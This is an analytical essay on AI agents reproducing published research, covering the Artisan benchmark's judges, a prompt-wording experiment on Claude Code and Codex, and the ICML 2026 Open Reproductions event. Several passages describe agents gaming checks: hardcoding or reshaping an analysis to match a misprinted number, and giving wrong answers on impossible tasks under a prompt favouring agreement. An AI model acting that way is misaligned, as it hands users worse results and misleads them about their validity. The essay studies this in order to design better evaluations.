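Here the mask would mislead an honest agent. The printed exponent has six digits and the correct one has three, so before submitting, the agent would conclude that its result was wrong.

For AXA, the artifact is wrong. It gives 1 where the paper reports 14, because the script that counts changed lines of code has small errors. Rerunning the script gives the same wrong count every time, so somebody had to read the code to find out that the paper's number was better.

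### A judge that assumes the paper is right

Artisan's output judge treats the target table as correct. Some tables in the benchmark had inconsistencies, and the authors had warned of small differences in three others, so Baek and Pradel used corrected versions of all of these. Someone who uses Artisan on a new paper has only the printed table, so the judge will treat any errors in it as correct.

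Suppose a user gives Artisan the table by Nam and colleagues as printed. The agent writes a sound script that prints 0.15, and the judge rejects it because the table has 1.15. The agent can't report that the paper is wrong, so it either keeps trying until it runs out of steps or finds a way to print 1.15. The method judge should reject a script with 1.15 typed in. But if the agent changes the analysis until it produces 1.15, the script may pass both judges, and the user receives a worse script than the one Artisan rejected.

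The judge cannot simply be made more lenient, because the pressure to match the printed number is useful when that number is right. It led Artisan to the missing p-value correction in the study by Zid and colleagues, and it could lead a better agent to repair AXA's counting script.

Correcting the tables also raised Artisan's success rate. In 18 of the 20 inconsistent tables, the problem is a misprint or a changed artifact, so a script that computes its results instead of copying them cannot match the printed numbers. At least one agent reproduced the corrected version of 12 of these 18. Artisan with GPT-5.1 missed only six tables that some other agent or model reproduced, so it must have reproduced at least six of the 12. With the printed tables as targets, it would therefore have had between 32 and 38 successes instead of 44, unless it had found a way to match the wrong numbers.

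A better design would let the agent dispute a number by submitting its script with a list of the cells it believes are wrong and its reasons. A person could then decide. Agents might abuse this option to avoid difficult work, but the user would at least see the result that the judge had rejected. *ImpossibleBench* gives some reason for optimism, since letting models stop and ask for a human greatly reduced cheating by two of those it tested.

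### What can a user conclude from repeated rejection?

The same figures give a rough estimate of how often repeated rejection points to a real problem. If the printed tables had been the targets, Artisan would have failed on 22 to 28 of the 60, including all 20 inconsistent tables. So 71% to 91% of its failures would have been on tables that disagree with the released files.

When a weaker agent fails to reproduce a table, that is weaker evidence that the table is inconsistent. Mini-swe-agent with GPT-5.1 reproduced only 14 of the tables and failed on at least 46, of which at most 20 (43%) could have been inconsistent.

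These percentages depend on which papers Baek and Pradel chose, and an agent can fail on an inconsistent table for an unrelated reason. Artisan ran out of steps on a table affected by one of the two artifact faults, mostly while searching through files. Repeated rejection by a good agent is a reason to compare its output with the paper by hand, but it doesn't show that the paper is wrong.

The number of cells that stay masked can help show whether the script or the paper is wrong. Each of the four rounding errors affected one cell, while the copying mistakes affected between two and five. Only four tables had more than five differing numbers, and in all four the released artifact differed from the original. If one cell stays masked while the rest of a large table matches, a misprint is a good first guess. If a whole column doesn't match, the user should first check whether the script leaves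 out a step, then ask the authors which version of the files they used.

It also helps to compare the rejected scripts. If the agent gets 0.15 by two different methods, that is some evidence for 0.15, particularly if it wrote one of the scripts without using the authors' code. If its result changes with every submission, it is probably searching for the printed number.

### Asking an agent to agree with the paper

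Instructions that sound harmless can also lead an agent to force agreement with the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a research leader who tells an agent to make sure a reproduction agrees with the published findings. Suppose the released code gives an effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, while the paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03. The agent could drop some participants or change the control variables until it gets 0.18, and then describe this as a check of alternative methods.

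Their test of such an instruction was the prompt that asked Claude Code and Codex for the defensible results closest to the paper's. They wrote it in the voice of the project's leader and presented the task as a way to report uncertainty transparently. Both agents had the paper, so the fairest comparison is with the runs in which they had it and an ordinary prompt:

| Agent and measure | Ordinary prompt | Prompt favouring agreement |
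|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all 221 tasks | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, papers with every answer correct | 80.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all 221 tasks | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, papers with every answer correct | 41.4% | 44.4% |
| Codex, ten impossible tasks | 90.0% | 60.0% |

On the impossible tasks, where the right answer is "No Data", Codex gave a wrong answer in 3 of 30 attempts with the ordinary prompt and in 12 with the other prompt. Claude Code's wrong answers fell from 11 to 9, which could easily be chance. Alizadeh and colleagues report that both agents' scores declined, but they compare Claude Code with its score from runs without the paper, so only the Codex results are evidence that the wording did harm.

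The experiment also could not detect the behavior in their example, because on every reproducible task an agent that searched for the printed number would get full marks, just like one that ran the code faithfully.

A better test would use results where the code and the paper disagree. Baek and Pradel's 20 tables would work if the agents received the original misprints as targets. Researchers could then count how often an agent reports the disagreement and how often it changes the analysis to remove it.

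### When two teams reach opposite verdicts

At the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions event, many people looked for such disagreements at once. Hugging Face and the research site alphaXiv organized the event, which ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026, according to Hugging Face's event page, *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Abid reports that participants published 6,816 logbooks of their agents' experiments, covering 35,908 claims from 2,226 papers.

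An automated judge read each logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. In 23% of the papers, or about 510, it marked at least one claim as falsified or contested.

The scoring did not favour agreement with the paper. Hugging Face (2026) gave two points for fully reproducing or fully falsifying a claim, one for a small-scale reproduction, and none for anything else. This was fairer than a loop that accepts only matching numbers, but it rewarded definite answers, because a participant who could not tell whether a claim held got nothing.

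According to a reply to the participant ProCreations, who was second on the leaderboard, the public verdicts conflict on 405 claims across 240 papers. GLM-5.2, the model that judged every logbook, marked each of these claims as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Of the 267 claims that ProCreations had falsified, 142 were marked as verified in someone else's logbook.

One of these conflicts concerns a mathematical result that covers a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested 2/3 in 60 settings and found the result fails there. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5, found the result held, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both conclusions because each followed from the evidence in that participant's logbook. But if ProCreations's calculation is right, the result as stated is false, even if it holds at every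 smaller value.

A verdict from this judge is therefore an assessment of one logbook, and someone still has to compare the logbooks to find out whether the paper is right. When people reviewed some of the claimed falsifications, they confirmed several and disproved others. According to Abid, the confirmed problems include:

- a flawed theorem about robustness;
- counterexamples that appear only in long runs, so short experiments miss them;
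- a paper whose code trains the model on a different objective from the one in its theory;
- an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long.

Some authors have confirmed the findings about their papers and started on corrections. Verified claims can also be wrong, because some counterexamples appear late and an agent that stops its experiment early can miss them.

Many of the event's experiments were also not strict reproductions. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, notes that many papers come without code, in which case an agent has to write its own. The rules let participants replace a commercial model with a similar open one and still earn full points. This makes more papers testable, but if the result differs, the replacement may be the reason.

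Smaller experiments have the same weakness. The logbook collection *Repro* concludes that a reported accuracy of 18% in matching images taken from different viewpoints "does not reproduce at reduced scale". That is an honest description, but the smaller scale could have caused the lower accuracy. Another logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, tests claims about better reasoning and cheaper inference indirectly, by measuring whether a model solves more problems when it gets several attempts. Any result would be very weak evidence about the paper's own method.

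### Evidence that a result does not reproduce

Anyone who says that a published number is wrong should release a script that others can run. The script should start from a named version of the artifact, because authors may replace the files, as AXA's did, and it should print its number beside the published one. The event's rules required a full record of the agent's session only from participants competing for the two special prizes, one of which was for the best falsification. It would be sensible to require one for every claimed falsification, since the record shows whether the agent changed the method or gave up early.

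A claim about whether a paper reproduces also has to specify which data the attempt started from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 67 teams that examined 64 articles from that journal under a common protocol. The teams could not reproduce 9.0% of the articles when they started from the authors' final dataset, and 37.3% when they started from the raw data. An attempt from the raw data may fail only because the authors did not release their data-cleaning code, even though their final analysis still gives the printed numbers.

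A claimed error is much easier to check when the claim points to its exact location. In Iversen, Nasri and colleagues' *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, an agent compared papers with their code, and a second pass tried to refute each discrepancy. This left 609 discrepancies in 87 papers, each with references to specific passages and lines of code, and about half with a runnable check. Machine learning researchers examined 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. A real discrepancy does not always change the results, so the next step is to correct the code and see which numbers change.

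The authors' reply matters most when the released artifact may differ from the original, because only they can say which files they used. If they confirm an error, that is strong evidence, since they have little reason to admit a mistake they did not make. Silence is weak evidence either way. If a dispute continues, the critic can write it up for peer review, but few such papers appear. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for its track at NeurIPS this December, while roughly 510 ICML papers had a falsified or contested claim.

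A second attempt should test the same claim under the same conditions, because correct results from two different experiments can disagree. It should be written by someone who has not seen the first script, so that they are less likely to repeat its mistakes, and it should avoid reusing the same doubtful code where possible. If ten agents had run AXA's original counting script, they would all have got the same wrong number, and their agreement would have made a correct paper look wrong.
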